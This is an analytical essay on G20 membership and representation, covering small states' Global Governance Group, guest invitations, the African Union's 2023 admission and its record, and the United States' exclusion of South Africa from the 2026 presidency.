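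Ban Ki-moon's position was uncertain even while the group was making its requests. Shortly before the Toronto summit of June 2010, Menon said he was "a little perplexed" to hear that Ban would go as an observer, because he understood that Ban had been invited to take part fully. *Smaller Nations Fear Marginalisation by Elite G20* (Deen 2010) quotes Menon as saying that hosts should send such invitations "automatically without a need to ask for one". Cooper counts Ban's attendance among the group's achievements and says it followed persistent lobbying, amid fears that Canada would leave him out. South Korea invited the UN to the next summit, along with the IMF, the World Bank and four other international organisations.

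But the G20 never made the Secretary-General's invitation automatic. Resolution 67/289 covered only the Assembly's own procedures, asking its president to arrange meetings between the Secretary-General and the member states about his part in G20 summits. His attendance became a strong custom, which lasted until the United States, as host, left the UN, the IMF and the World Bank off its guest list for December 2026, as Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) report in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*.

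### Variable geometry and the five guests

Yeo explained variable geometry by example, saying that Singapore and Switzerland should take part when the G20 discussed financial institutions, and New Zealand when it discussed agriculture. In its 2011 letter, the group defined the idea more exactly, proposing that "varying subsets of countries" work on each problem, chosen for their specific interest in it or established expertise. This would keep each meeting small and still include the countries with the most at stake. However, the group did not say who would decide which countries had enough at stake, and if the G20 decided, outsiders would still depend on its goodwill.

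In the Seoul Summit Document, reproduced by the G20 Research Group, the leaders reported "a broad consensus on a set of principles" for inviting non-members to summits. Each summit would have "no more than five non-member invitees", including at least two African countries. The principles reserved no places for any other group. The phrase "broad consensus" is weaker than the G20's usual "we agree" and may mean that some members had doubts.

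South Korea had already chosen its guests by then. Deen (2010), in *G20 Summit Cracks Open Door to Five Non-Members*, lists them with the reason for each:

| Guest in Seoul | Reason for the invitation |
|---|---|
| Malawi | Chair of the African Union |
| Ethiopia | Chair of the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD) |
| Vietnam | Chair of ASEAN |
| Singapore | "Chair" of the 3G |
| Spain | One of the ten largest economies, and a participant in the previous four summits |

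Menon was generous in saying that the list appeared to show the G20 moving towards variable geometry, which would have matched countries to subjects. South Korea invited these countries to a whole summit because they chaired something or had large economies. A better example of variable geometry is earlier in the Seoul document, where the leaders set up a partnership on financial inclusion (getting bank accounts and credit to poor people and small firms) and opened it to "interested non-G20 countries".

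Singapore was also invited as chair of the 3G, a post that did not exist. Menon pointed out that the group had only a convenor of its meetings, so Singapore could not claim to represent it but would try to convey its members' views.

If two of the five guest seats go to Africa and one to Spain, only two remain for all other non-members. In Seoul, both went to Southeast Asian members of the 3G, and no guest came from Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands or Central Asia.

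In the African Union's *Decision on the Outcome of G20 Summit*, from January 2011, African governments welcomed the two seats but called on the G20 to give them to the countries chairing the African Union and NEPAD. The Seoul wording lets the host choose any two African countries. The 3G's request on regional organisations was partly met. Their chairs attended as guests, but only the African Union obtained a permanent seat, in 2023.

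Hosts have also exceeded the ceiling on guests. Bradford and Coulibaly put the usual number of guest leaders at six. No member seems to have objected, and non-members would have little reason to object to an extra place.

### What a guest may do

The G20 has no charter defining guests' rights, so they depend on custom and the host's wishes. Guest leaders attend the summit and may speak. Guests can also join much of the preparation, as Singapore has done. According to *Group of Twenty (G20)*, by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, hosts have invited Singapore to the summits "and its related processes", and in 2024 it contributed to the discussions both for itself and as convenor of the 3G. The preparatory meetings are arguably worth more than the summit, since officials settle much of the communiqué there.

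A guest cannot block the communiqué, because only members have to agree to it. Singapore, as a guest, can argue against a paragraph but cannot hold it up as Argentina, a member, can. A guest also cannot hold the presidency, which brings control over the agenda and the invitations.

A guest cannot count on coming back, either. Singapore has the best record of any country that relies on being asked each year, with invitations in 2010, 2011 and every year from 2013 to 2025. In 2012 the host, Mexico, invited Chile but not Singapore. Cooper sees this as a sign of the 3G's maturity, because Singapore willingly let Chile do much of the group's work for a year. The choice also fits the tendency of hosts to favour their own region. Both explanations may be true, but in either case Mexico decided whether to invite Singapore.

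Spain is the exception because it has a standing invitation. South Korea invited Spain partly because it had already attended four summits. By that reasoning, an early invitation can become grounds for later ones, which puts countries that missed the first few summits at a disadvantage.

### Did a guest ever change an outcome?

The Seoul summit provides the best evidence because the 3G submitted written requests to the G20's working group on development six weeks beforehand. The table compares the 3G's main requests with what the leaders agreed. "Aid for Trade" is aid that helps poor countries build the ports, customs systems and industries they need to export.

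| The 3G's request, 27 September 2010 | The Seoul document, 12 November 2010 |
|---|---|
| An early end to the Doha Round of world trade talks | A promise to finish the talks, with 2011 as a "critical window of opportunity" |
| Duty-free, quota-free access for exports from the least developed countries | "Progress toward" such access, in line with earlier commitments made in Hong Kong |
| Aid for Trade at its existing level from 2011 to 2015 | Aid for Trade at or above its 2006–08 average beyond 2011 |
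| New ways of financing development | A panel to recommend ways of financing infrastructure |
| A part for non-members in the working group's discussions | A separate partnership on financial inclusion, open to non-members |

The match is close but is weak evidence of the 3G's influence, even though Menon thanked the G20 for considering the group's views. G20 governments had already promised the market access at a World Trade Organization meeting in Hong Kong in 2005, and South Korea, as a recently poor country, had its own reasons for putting development on the agenda. The 3G may have helped to keep these items in the text, or it may equally have asked for things it knew were coming.

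Persuading the G20 to agree did not guarantee a guest results, either. The leaders did not finish the trade talks in the time they had set, and in July 2013 the General Assembly expressed "serious concern at the lack of progress" in those talks.

Before the Los Cabos summit of June 2012, the 3G sent proposals on sustainable development and on relations with the UN. Mexico replied that the meeting had taken the proposals into account and that they had contributed to its success. Hosts tend to write such things, and the summary of the reply in the Secretary-General's 2013 report identifies no decision that the proposals changed. The 3G's ministers evidently wanted more, since only three months later they asked the G20 to go beyond consultation. There is good evidence that guests took part, but no clear case of their participation changing a decision.

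### Who gained?

Cooper finds "a strong element of symbolism" in the group's achievements. He writes that it produced little immediate material benefit and that the practical gains went largely to individual states. Singapore gained the most, using the group's numbers to move towards "inside status" at the G20. Cooper remarks that Switzerland would have been the more natural representative.

Singapore earned its place in the sense that it did most of the work. It held monthly meetings, drafted the papers and lobbied in New York with resources that most small states lack. The results sometimes reflect its interests. In his statement after Seoul, on behalf of 27 countries, Menon discussed urbanisation at length and hoped that "liveable cities" would become a major objective of the next summit. It is easier to see why a city-state would want this than why it would be a priority for Botswana.

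The guest seat also did not settle the grievance that had brought the group together. Singapore left the grey list by signing tax agreements, a year before it attended its first G20 summit. Cooper says that the 3G's members dealt with the tax question mostly bilaterally, and that the group's idea of variable geometry became somewhat less urgent as the pressure eased.

There is still a reasonable case that access mattered. Cooper himself argues that the small states avoided the worst kinds of exclusion and got the G20 to deal with the UN, which it might otherwise have kept ignoring. In 2009 Singapore complained of being surprised. A government with officials in the preparatory meetings is much less likely to be surprised, can warn others, and has time to find a member willing to raise its objection, which is the closest a guest can come to a veto. A seat probably would not have kept Singapore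 off the grey list, since Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg were on it despite the EU's seat, but it would have given Singapore some months to sign agreements first.

Cooper's praise deserves a little caution because he and Bessma Momani presented their work on the 3G at Singapore's mission to the UN in July 2014, according to the University of Waterloo (2014), where he taught. Such presentations are ordinary for a scholar of diplomacy and don't prove bias. If anything, this one makes his judgment that the gains were largely symbolic more convincing, because his hosts would have preferred a more favorable one.

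### Whom does the group speak for?

The 3G accurately describes itself as a group of small and medium-sized states, but that description omits how rich many of them are. Its members include Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. About two-thirds are high-income by the World Bank's classification, and only Rwanda and Senegal are on the UN's list of least developed countries. Those two and Botswana are the only African members, and Cooper writes that they kept a low profile. The group has no members from South Asia or Central Asia, and no Pacific island states.

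Of the 97 UN members with neither a G20 seat nor a regional union to represent them, 24 belong to the 3G. The 3G's full membership has roughly 430 million people, about half of them in Vietnam and the Philippines. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are not members, together have about as many people as the whole 3G.

This need not discredit the group. It never claimed a mandate from other non-members, and Menon told Chowdhury that any country could join if it accepted the 3G's principles. Several of its requests would also help countries outside it. A briefing for the General Assembly is open to Bolivia and Bangladesh on the same terms as Singapore, and so was Brazil's 2024 meeting. But only the guest can use a guest seat. If a host invites the 3G's convenor and considers that it has heard from small states, it has heard from a fairly prosperous selection of them, and only from their governments.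 Cooper notes that the group, for all its talk of inclusion, made no apparent room for civil society.

Chowdhury admired the initiative and considered the gap from Bangladesh's perspective. Six of Asia's least developed countries were then in or next to South Asia, and he thought their main handicap was that they had too few people trained for complicated international negotiations. He proposed that Singapore's institutes train negotiators so that these countries could make their own case.

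## How did the African Union get a permanent seat, and what has it changed?

Until September 2023 South Africa was the only African country with a seat in the G20, and the other 53 African members of the UN depended on invitations. Hosts customarily invited the country chairing the African Union and a representative of NEPAD, the Union's development agency, according to Development Reimagined's *Why the G20 Needs the AU* (2023). The Union was officially an "invited international organisation" (Reuters, 2023) and, like any guest, could not block a communiqué.

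The African Union (AU) has 55 member states and is based in Addis Ababa. One member, the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara, does not belong to the UN. The heads of state meet as the Assembly, usually in February, and a different one chairs it each year. Foreign ministers form the Executive Council, ambassadors in Addis Ababa sit on a standing committee, and full-time officials work for the Commission.

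### The campaign

The AU's spokesperson, Ebba Kalondo, said in 2023 that the organisation had sought full membership for seven years, according to JURIST's *G20 announces African Union as new permanent member at India summit* (2023). MyJoyOnline's *G20 admits African Union as permanent member* credits the idea to Macky Sall, the Senegalese president who chaired the AU in 2022, but he more likely turned a quiet request into a public campaign. In September 2022 he told the UN General Assembly that a seat would mean "that Africa can, at last, be represented where decisions are taken".

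In February 2023 the Assembly of the African Union (2023) commended Sall and asked him to continue, although his term as chair was over. It thanked the G20 members that had already promised support, without naming them, and called on the others to follow. Development Reimagined, a consultancy, wanted two seats for the AU, but the heads of state asked for only one. They also recognised the G20 as "the main forum for global economic, trade and financial dialogue". Kirton's argument that applicants treat the G20 as legitimate is stronger here than in most cases because the heads of state put their recognition in writing, though applicants have good reason to be polite.

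India held the presidency that year, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed the AU's admission in June, according to *G20 admits African Union as permanent member at New Delhi summit* (2023). DW's *AU to join G20 as India boosts Global South* (2023) noted that India was competing with China for influence in the developing world. Modi also faced a national election the following year and had used the presidency to improve his standing as a statesman, according to Africanews' *African Union admitted as permanent G20 member* (2023).

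In the EEAS's *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell* (2023), the EU's foreign policy chief said the European Union had "strongly supported" the AU because a seat would bring in the voice of Africa's population and its share of the world economy. Channel Africa's *AU to convene G20 retreat in Equatorial Guinea* also describes South Africa's role in the admission as pivotal.

The existing members probably agreed more easily because they gave up little by admitting the AU. None of them lost or had to share a seat, and none gave up a turn as host, since the AU stays outside the rotation. The shared seats that Støre wanted would have required several of them to make sacrifices.

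### Admission without a rule

On 9 September 2023 Modi opened the New Delhi summit by inviting the AU's chair, President Azali Assoumani of the Comoros, to take a seat. Mail & Guardian's *African Union secured admission to wealthy and influential G20* (2023) reported that the existing members had agreed by consensus to admit the AU. It was the first change in the G20's membership since 1999.

The leaders gave their reasons for admitting the AU in the summit declaration, writing that they "strongly believe" its inclusion would help with "the global challenges of our time" (African Business, *African Union and presidents welcome G20 membership*, 2023). They added that "Africa plays an important role in the global economy" (Njaaga, *G20 welcomes African Union as permanent member, pledges support for Africa*, 2023).

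Neither reason gives other regions a criterion they could use to apply for a seat. ASEAN's members together produce somewhat more than Africa's roughly 3.2 percent of world output, and hosts had customarily invited ASEAN's chair as well, so both reasons also apply to ASEAN. Nobody announced a rule that the G20 admits organisations covering most of a continent. One might infer such a rule, but it is easy to construct afterwards, like the ranking that nearly reproduces the list of member countries.

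### One seat for 55 states

The AU divides its G20 work between its Commission and whichever country holds the AU chair. The table shows this division, as set out in the AU's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026).

| G20 meeting | Who leads for the AU | Who assists |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The president chairing the AU | The head of the Commission |
| Foreign ministers | The chair of the Executive Council | The head of the Commission |
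| Finance ministers and central bank governors | The chair of the AU's finance committee | The commissioner for economic development |
| Other ministers | The chair of the relevant AU committee | The commissioner for that subject |
| Sherpas | The commissioner for economic development | A deputy from the country chairing the AU |

A politician from a member state leads the AU's delegation at every G20 meeting except the sherpas', where officials negotiate most of the text. In February 2024, *How Africa organizes itself will make or break AU's G21 membership* (Aggad and Dersso, 2024) reported a proposal to take the sherpa from the country chairing the AU and the deputy from the AU Commission. Aggad and Dersso favoured this because it would put a government's authority behind the negotiator. A year later, when the AU sent a delegation to the first foreign ministers' meeting of South Africa's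 G20 presidency, the sherpa was instead a commissioner, Albert Muchanga, and his deputy was an Angolan diplomat (African Union, 2025).

The AU's chief negotiator, or sherpa, works for the AU Commission rather than for the country chairing the union. This favours continuity, because a sherpa from the chairing country would have had to learn the job every year. The Comoros held the chair at the New Delhi summit, Angola held it for Johannesburg in 2025, and Burundi holds it for Miami in December 2026. The disadvantage is that the Commission cannot commit any member state to anything.

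The African Union's *Decision on the Report on the Modalities of Participation and Priorities* (2024) sets out how the AU agrees on its G20 positions. "Knowledge partners", including the African Development Bank, the UN's economic commission for Africa and eight regional economic communities, research a subject. The Commission turns the research into a draft position, and the AU's political bodies adopt it before its representatives present it to the G20. Between summits, the ambassadors in Addis Ababa supervise the process. Aggad and Dersso worried that this might be too slow, since the Assembly normally meets in February and G20 drafts circulate all year. They suggested that once the G20 host had announced its priorities, the AU's chair should give the Assembly's annual summit a detailed proposal to debate and refine. The Assembly's Bureau (a small group of leaders) and the Executive Council,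 at its mid-year meeting, would coordinate between summits.

When the AU was admitted, it had suspended six members because military juntas ruled them, according to DW. Those governments had no part in any of this, but their citizens are among the 1.4 billion people the AU represents.

The larger weakness is a shortage of staff. The African Union's *G20 Leadership Summit 2025* (2025) counts 22 G20 working groups that year, many of them meeting in parallel. Alfaro-Pelico (2026), in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States' G20 Presidency*, writes that the AU has positions but too few technical experts to defend them "line by line". Its G20 coordination unit was still not permanent in August 2026. He predicts that without a year-round staff "every presidency will open with the same scramble", and he wants member states to lend the AU people from their finance ministries.

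Money is part of the problem. In 2024 the Executive Council urged member states to find ways to finance the AU's participation themselves. Aggad and Dersso wanted the technical staff to be funded only from the AU's own budget, to keep its agenda independent. The concern is reasonable, because the European Union has long been one of the AU's main donors and is also a G20 member.

### The European Union's seat

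The two unions have the same formal status, but the European Union can do much more with it. Its members have given it the power to make trade policy, and the countries that use the euro share a central bank. The AU has no central bank and, as Aggad and Dersso stress, no authority to act for its members on most of the G20's subjects. The European Union can therefore offer to cut a tariff, while the AU would first have to consult its 55 member governments.

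The other difference is that the European Union's largest members do not depend on its seat. France, Germany and Italy have their own seats, and Spain has a standing invitation. The EU's 27 members have four of the G20's 21 seats, including the EU's own, while Africa's 54 UN members have two. Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria, among the continent's largest economies, have to rely on the AU, though Nigeria and Egypt can now also attend as invitees.

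Small European states have reason to doubt that the EU will stand up to its biggest members in the G20, as Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg discovered in 2009. African states have less reason to worry about this, because South Africa is the only one with its own seat. But they have depended heavily on South Africa's experience. In 2024 the AU's Executive Council asked South Africa's sherpa to explain how the G20 worked. In 2026 Paul-Simon Handy of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, said South Africa was still helping the AU to frame its contributions and organise its G20 meetings.

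### Brazil's year, 2024

Brazil had already chosen hunger and poverty, the energy transition and reform of global institutions as its priorities when the AU's Executive Council met in February 2024 to choose the AU's. The ministers promised to support the first two and to mobilise African countries for Brazil's new alliance against hunger. Their own list covered development, reform of international finance, farming, energy, trade and vaccine manufacturing.

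The two lists overlap so much that it is hard to separate the AU's influence from Brazil's sympathy. The AU's more specific requests are a better guide to its influence. It wanted higher credit ratings for African governments, because lenders charge more to borrowers with poor ratings. It also wanted to improve the Common Framework, the G20's arrangement for restructuring the debts of the poorest countries, and to add a further arrangement that would include middle-income countries. Neither request came from Brazil's list or was close to settled when Brazil handed the presidency to South Africa.

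On tax, the ministers looked mainly to the UN, where the General Assembly had voted in December 2023 to work towards a convention on tax cooperation. The Executive Council wanted the AU to back its ambassadors in New York and to lobby the G20 to join them. Putting the UN first was sensible because African states have 54 votes in the General Assembly but only two seats in the G20, which does not vote.

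### South Africa's year, 2025

In 2025 African concerns finally dominated the agenda. South Africa's finance priorities included unaffordable debt, the high cost of borrowing, and more lending by the World Bank and the regional development banks. South Africa struggled to get agreement, and the first finance meeting, in Cape Town in February, ended without a communiqué, as the G20's *Chair's Summary 1st Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2025) records.

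The Lomé Declaration, a common African position on debt, is the best candidate for an achievement of the AU's own. Kachingwe (2026), in *Empowering Africa's Voice Within the G20*, reports that the AU's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed it in October 2025. Kachingwe also reports that its language went directly into the outcome of a UN conference on development finance in Seville and contributed to a G20 ministerial declaration on debt that October.

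The October endorsement came too late to influence the Seville conference, which took place in the middle of the year, but African governments had already adopted the declaration in Lomé in May. The timing makes an influence on the G20 more plausible, although South Africa chaired the G20's talks and wanted much the same outcome. If the declaration did shape the Seville text, the AU's clearest success on debt came at the UN, where African states could take part without a G20 seat.

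The other main result was the Africa Engagement Framework, a five-year plan for the G20 to keep working on debt, development banks, borrowing costs and cross-border infrastructure in Africa. The finance ministers agreed to launch it in October. South Africa's National Treasury, in *National Treasury on Fourth Meeting of G20 Finance Ministers* (2025), presented it as a key legacy of South Africa's presidency. Kachingwe warns that the framework does not bind later hosts.

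At the Johannesburg summit in November, the leaders agreed to give more attention to poor countries' debts and unfair borrowing conditions. The United States boycotted the summit and did not sign the declaration. According to Africanews, Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, said West African countries paid up to eight times as much interest on international loans as rich countries. "Africa doesn't need charity," he said, "but fair borrowing conditions." Namibia's president complained that lenders considered her country high-risk although it had just repaid a $750 million bond on time. These two presidents gave the summit's most vivid evidence on borrowing costs, but they attended as South Africa's guests, and a less sympathetic host could have left them out.

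SADC's *Historic G20 Summit in Johannesburg Charts Path for Inclusive Global Growth* (2025), a statement by the southern African regional bloc, lists several gains for the continent. The leaders welcomed a second phase of the Compact with Africa, a G20 programme to attract private investment, which Angola and Zambia joined. They also supported reforms to increase development banks' lending and a new seat for sub-Saharan Africa on the IMF's board. But the Compact dates from 2017, and the IMF had added the board seat in 2024. The statement also describes the G20 as 19 countries and the European Union, omitting the African Union, which had become a member at the New Delhi summit two years earlier.

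### The American year, 2026

The American presidency is the closest thing to a test, though a harsh one, of what the seat can do by itself, because the AU kept its seat but no longer had a sympathetic host. The United States did not invite South Africa to the year's meetings, and its October list for the Miami summit again left out South Africa while adding Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

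In September 2026, the journalist Peter Fabricius, who writes for the Institute for Security Studies, assessed the AU's performance in allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* The United States had scheduled four ministerial meetings before the summit, compared with South Africa's 25, and had dropped almost all of South Africa's development agenda. Fabricius found little resistance to these changes from the AU or from other members that care about development.

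In April the AU held a retreat in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, to align African positions and adopt a roadmap for the year. The AU's sherpa, Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, said there that leaving out South Africa risked undermining the G20's principles of inclusivity and consensus. Channel Africa reported a growing debate over whether the AU should boycott the Miami summit in solidarity. Belobe answered that Africa still had to secure "the greatest possible outcomes" from the year.

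By September the AU did not appear to have published the roadmap or any other document from the retreat. Priyal Singh, a colleague of Fabricius, said the retreat had produced a roadmap, but that the AU had not kept the public informed of its priorities, negotiating aims or gains. Africans cannot hold the AU accountable for its results without knowing what it asked for.

Alfaro-Pelico gives a more favourable account of the AU's work in closed meetings. When the United States proposed "energy abundance" through deregulation, the AU replied that abundance for Africa had to begin with access to electricity for everyone. When the host raised excess industrial capacity in the trade discussions, the AU pointed out that Africa has about 2 percent of the world's manufacturing and could hardly be the cause. It also argued that artificial intelligence would do little for African hospitals and farms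 without reliable power and affordable internet connections. The AU made substantive arguments on the host's chosen subjects, but they may not have changed any G20 text. The finance ministers' meeting offers the best chance to check.

### What the AU agreed to in Asheville

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. South Africa was absent and none of the six guest countries was African, so the AU was the only African representative among the members and guest countries. The ministers could not issue a joint communiqué because China objected to four of the 17 paragraphs in what became the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026). Every other member present accepted the statement.

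The AU accepted all four of those paragraphs. One concerned disruption to energy trade, ongoing wars and safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Two dealt with trade imbalances, including a call for countries with large surpluses to rely less on exports. The fourth was about the Common Framework. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) links China's objection to that paragraph with the large debts that some countries owe China.

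Fabricius sees why the AU would support the paragraph on debt, and thinks it may share the worry about Chinese overproduction. He finds its silence on the Strait of Hormuz harder to explain. The United States had helped cause the disruption there by attacking Iran, and he is sure the AU shared China's indignation at the hypocrisy. But no other member objected either, so the AU's silence is weak evidence about the AU in particular.

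The paragraph on debt also came closest to what the AU wanted. The ministers acknowledged the need for "faster and more predictable debt treatments". They also said they were working to apply the Common Framework's lessons wherever countries owed "a meaningful share" of their foreign debt to G20 members. That wording seems to cover more than the poorest countries, as the AU's Executive Council had asked in 2024. By accepting it, the AU sided with the host against one of Africa's largest creditors. But the American government wanted the paragraph for its own reasons and might well have proposed it without the AU.

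The table follows the AU's three main financial concerns through the two presidencies.

| Subject | What the AU has sought | South Africa's presidency, 2025 | Asheville, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Quicker restructuring, for middle-income countries too | A ministerial declaration on debt | A promise to improve the Common Framework, without China's support |
| Borrowing costs | Fairer credit ratings | Part of the Africa Engagement Framework | "High costs of capital" in a list of obstacles to growth; nothing on ratings |
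| Development lending | Reform of international finance and a larger role for African lenders | Support for reforms to raise lending | Support for a plan to finance fertiliser supplies; no general increase |

The statement does not mention Africa or the Africa Engagement Framework, which the G20's finance ministers had launched ten months earlier to run for five years. It does commend "Trump Accounts", a savings scheme for American children. Kirton counts 41 commitments in the statement, four of them on development, but Fabricius regards only the item on debt as developmental.

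As a member, the AU could have withheld its agreement until the ministers at least named the framework, which it could not have done as a guest. China showed in the same meeting how effective withholding agreement is. But this would have been risky for a new member with few staff and no ally from its own continent in the room, and it would have endangered the paragraph on debt. The AU's restraint was defensible, but it leaves the main advantage of membership over guest status largely untested.

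The comparison suggests that the host has more influence over the G20's agenda than the AU does. Borrowing costs and development lending were central under South Africa and almost disappeared under the United States, although the AU had the same seat in both years and more experience in the second. But one year under an unusually hostile host is not much evidence. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Belobe has said she looks forward to a return to "regular order".

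### Repair or symbol?

Xi Jinping told the AU's leaders in February 2024 that admission had "enhanced Africa's representation and lifted its voice in global governance", according to PTI's *African Union Joins G20*. The claim about representation is true. Admission gave 53 more UN members a representative, and it is the only reason anyone spoke for an African government in Asheville. Without it, the AU would have needed an invitation from a host that invited no African guests. The seat was most valuable in the year of the Asheville meeting, even though it achieved less then than in any other year, and that is a good reason not to call it merely symbolic.

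It is less clear how much the seat has changed. Kachingwe summarises two African conferences on the subject with the phrase "presence is not power". At the AU's Assembly in February 2026, The Gambia's government called the seat a "historic and strategic breakthrough" but added that membership alone was not a victory, according to The Point (2026). Both meant that African governments still had to pay for the staff and agree on the positions that would make the seat useful.

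Admission also partly answered the complaint that nobody had authorised the G20. Africa's heads of state asked for a seat through the African Union, to which they all belong, and decided in advance who would fill it. That is more consent than the G20 has from any other group of non-members. But they agreed to take part in its discussions, not to accept its decisions. A government such as Mali's, which was suspended from the African Union at the time of admission, could fairly say that it had agreed to neither.

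The change made little difference to countries outside the African Union. The G20 is no more accountable to Bolivia, for example, than it was before. The G20 has given no rule for which regions get a seat, so the complaint about arbitrary membership may even have become stronger. Bolivia's neighbours can now ask why one region without much economic weight has a seat and theirs does not.

### Who is still missing?

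The 97 UN members with neither a seat nor a regional union to represent them have about a fifth of the world's people.

| Region | UN members still unrepresented | Countries with their own seat |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| Europe outside the EU | 15 | Britain, Russia |
| Pacific | 13 | Australia |
| Middle East, including Turkey | 12 | Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
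| Southeast Asia | 10 | Indonesia |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | 8 | None |
| South Asia | 7 | India |
| East Asia | 2 | China, Japan, South Korea |

A neighbour's seat in the G20 is not much of a substitute for a country's own. Pakistan would not accept India as its spokesman, and Ukraine would certainly not accept Russia. The Caribbean, Central America and the Pacific islands are in the same position as most of Africa before 2023, except that hosts have never made a custom of inviting them.

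## Can the host shut a member out?

South Africa has belonged to the G20 since 1999 and chaired it in 2025. In 2026 the United States, as host, did not invite it to any of the year's ministerial meetings and left it off the list for the leaders' summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Nobody expelled South Africa, and its government says it is still a full member, but for a year its membership has given it little that a non-member such as Bolivia lacks.

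### From boycott to ban

The quarrel began well before the Johannesburg summit. In February 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, refused to attend the first meeting of G20 foreign ministers under South Africa's presidency. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Snubs G-20 Meeting Citing South Africa’s Focus on Equality* (2025) quotes his complaint that South Africa was using the G20 to promote "solidarity, equality, & sustainability", the presidency's official theme. Rubio said this meant "DEI and climate change" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

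In November Trump said that no American official would go to the leaders' summit. The White House then decided to send Marc Dillard, the acting ambassador in Pretoria, to the closing ceremony but not to the talks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At that ceremony the host's leader hands the G20 presidency to the next host's leader. President Cyril Ramaphosa refused to hand it to an embassy official. CFR calls the American plan insulting, and Ramaphosa's government called it a breach of protocol. The two sides completed the handover later, in a government building.

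On 26 November, three days after the summit closed, Trump announced on social media that South Africa would not be invited to the next one, at his golf resort in Doral. He has said the handover dispute was one reason. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that South Africa was not "worthy of Membership anywhere".

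Rubio confirmed the decision a week later in *America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio 2025), saying the United States would host "the world's 20 largest economies". He added that Poland now ranked among them and would "assume its rightful place in the G20". This is the closest any G20 government has recently come to stating a criterion for membership, but the US government does not apply it consistently. Spain and two other countries without their own seats have larger economies than Poland, and Argentina, like South Africa, falls outside the top 20.

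### The accusations and the answers

Trump's most serious charge is that South Africa is allowing a genocide of white farmers, which the Associated Press calls baseless. Violent robberies of white farmers happen, but experts told the agency that they are a tiny part of the country's crime and that Black farmers and farmworkers are victims too, which points to robbery as the usual motive. When Ramaphosa visited the White House in May 2025, Trump's staff played a video of a long line of white crosses that the administration falsely said marked farmers' graves.

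Trump also accuses South Africa's government of seizing white people's land. A new law lets the state take unused private land without compensation in rare cases, after attempts at compensation have failed. The law doesn't mention race, and the government has not yet used it to take any land. The government blames such accusations on misinformation from fringe groups that represent white interests. Critics at home say the government protects farming communities of every race badly, and opponents are challenging the land law in a South African court.

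The complaints about foreign policy have a firmer factual basis. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice and has long openly supported the Palestinian cause. Rubio went further, citing "its entertainment of Hamas sympathizers" and its relations with Iran, in a passage reproduced in The ONE Campaign's *ONE Campaign Statement on U.S. Decision to Exclude South Africa*. But a court case is an odd reason to exclude a country from a meeting on economic policy, especially when the host has invited Vladimir Putin.

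Only one group of charges concerns the G20 itself. Rubio accused South Africa of running its presidency with "spite, division, and radical agendas", as LatestLY reported. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, defended its leadership and denied that it had undermined consensus, according to SAnews' *Lamola responds to US criticism, defends SA's G20 Presidency*. The Americans have something of a case on consensus. South Africa had said before the summit that it would seek a consensus declaration whatever the United States did, and the leaders then adopted one that the United States had not signed, which stretches the usual meaning of "consensus". But the United States could have come to Johannesburg and blocked the text, as China did with four paragraphs in Asheville, whereas South Africa does not have that choice in Miami.

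The dispute extends far beyond the G20. The United States has expelled South Africa's ambassador, is phasing out its funding for the country's HIV programme, and in November 2026 announced South Africa's suspension from its main trade programme for Africa. These measures support the view of Simon Mabon, a professor of international politics at Lancaster University, who told Al Jazeera that Trump was bringing "grudges to bear" (reprinted in Dominican Republic Post, *South Africa, Ukraine, UN*, 2026).

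### Who else is on the list?

The table shows how the United States had treated the main parties by 8 December, six days before the summit.

| Country or organisation | Status in the G20 | Treatment by the host |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Member | No invitation |
| Russia | Member | Putin invited; his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, to attend |
| African Union | Member | Included from the first sherpas' meeting |
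| Poland | Non-member | Full guest at every level |
| Singapore | Non-member | Guest |
| Ukraine | Non-member, previously a guest | No invitation |
| UN, IMF and World Bank | Regular participants | No invitation for their heads |

Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had attended every summit since she took office in 2019, and World Bank president Ajay Banga had attended all three summits since 2023. Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) links the decision not to invite them to an American effort to streamline an agenda that Washington considered unwieldy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had attended the Johannesburg summit. His spokesman said on 3 December that the UN had not received an invitation and would attend if invited, according to Xinhua's *联合国称未收到出席二十国集团迈阿密峰会邀请* (2026).

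Streamlining explains the shorter agenda better than the guest list, since a host with room for 14 guests could have accommodated three more. After more than 40 countries had said they would come to Johannesburg, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised "a concentrated group in Miami", Devex reported. Yet Rubio now expects 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. Trump gave the number of extra participants as "14 or 15" and called it "very unusual". The leaders set a limit of five in Seoul.

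Averre (2026), in *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking*, names Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Qatar, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates among the guests from outside Europe. The last four belong to the Singapore-led Global Governance Group (3G). It is unclear whether Singapore will speak for the group or only for itself. The group's members have done rather well under this host, although in the same year the host ignored the group's request for a guaranteed place for the Secretary-General. The other three guests come from Central Asia and the Caucasus, where no country has a G20 seat. A host's freedom to choose can therefore bring in countries from neglected regions as well as shut out members.

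The United States has treated the African Union as an ordinary member. The State Department's attendance list for the sherpas' meeting of 15 and 16 December 2025, quoted by Asianet Newsable, includes the union and describes Poland as the only full guest.

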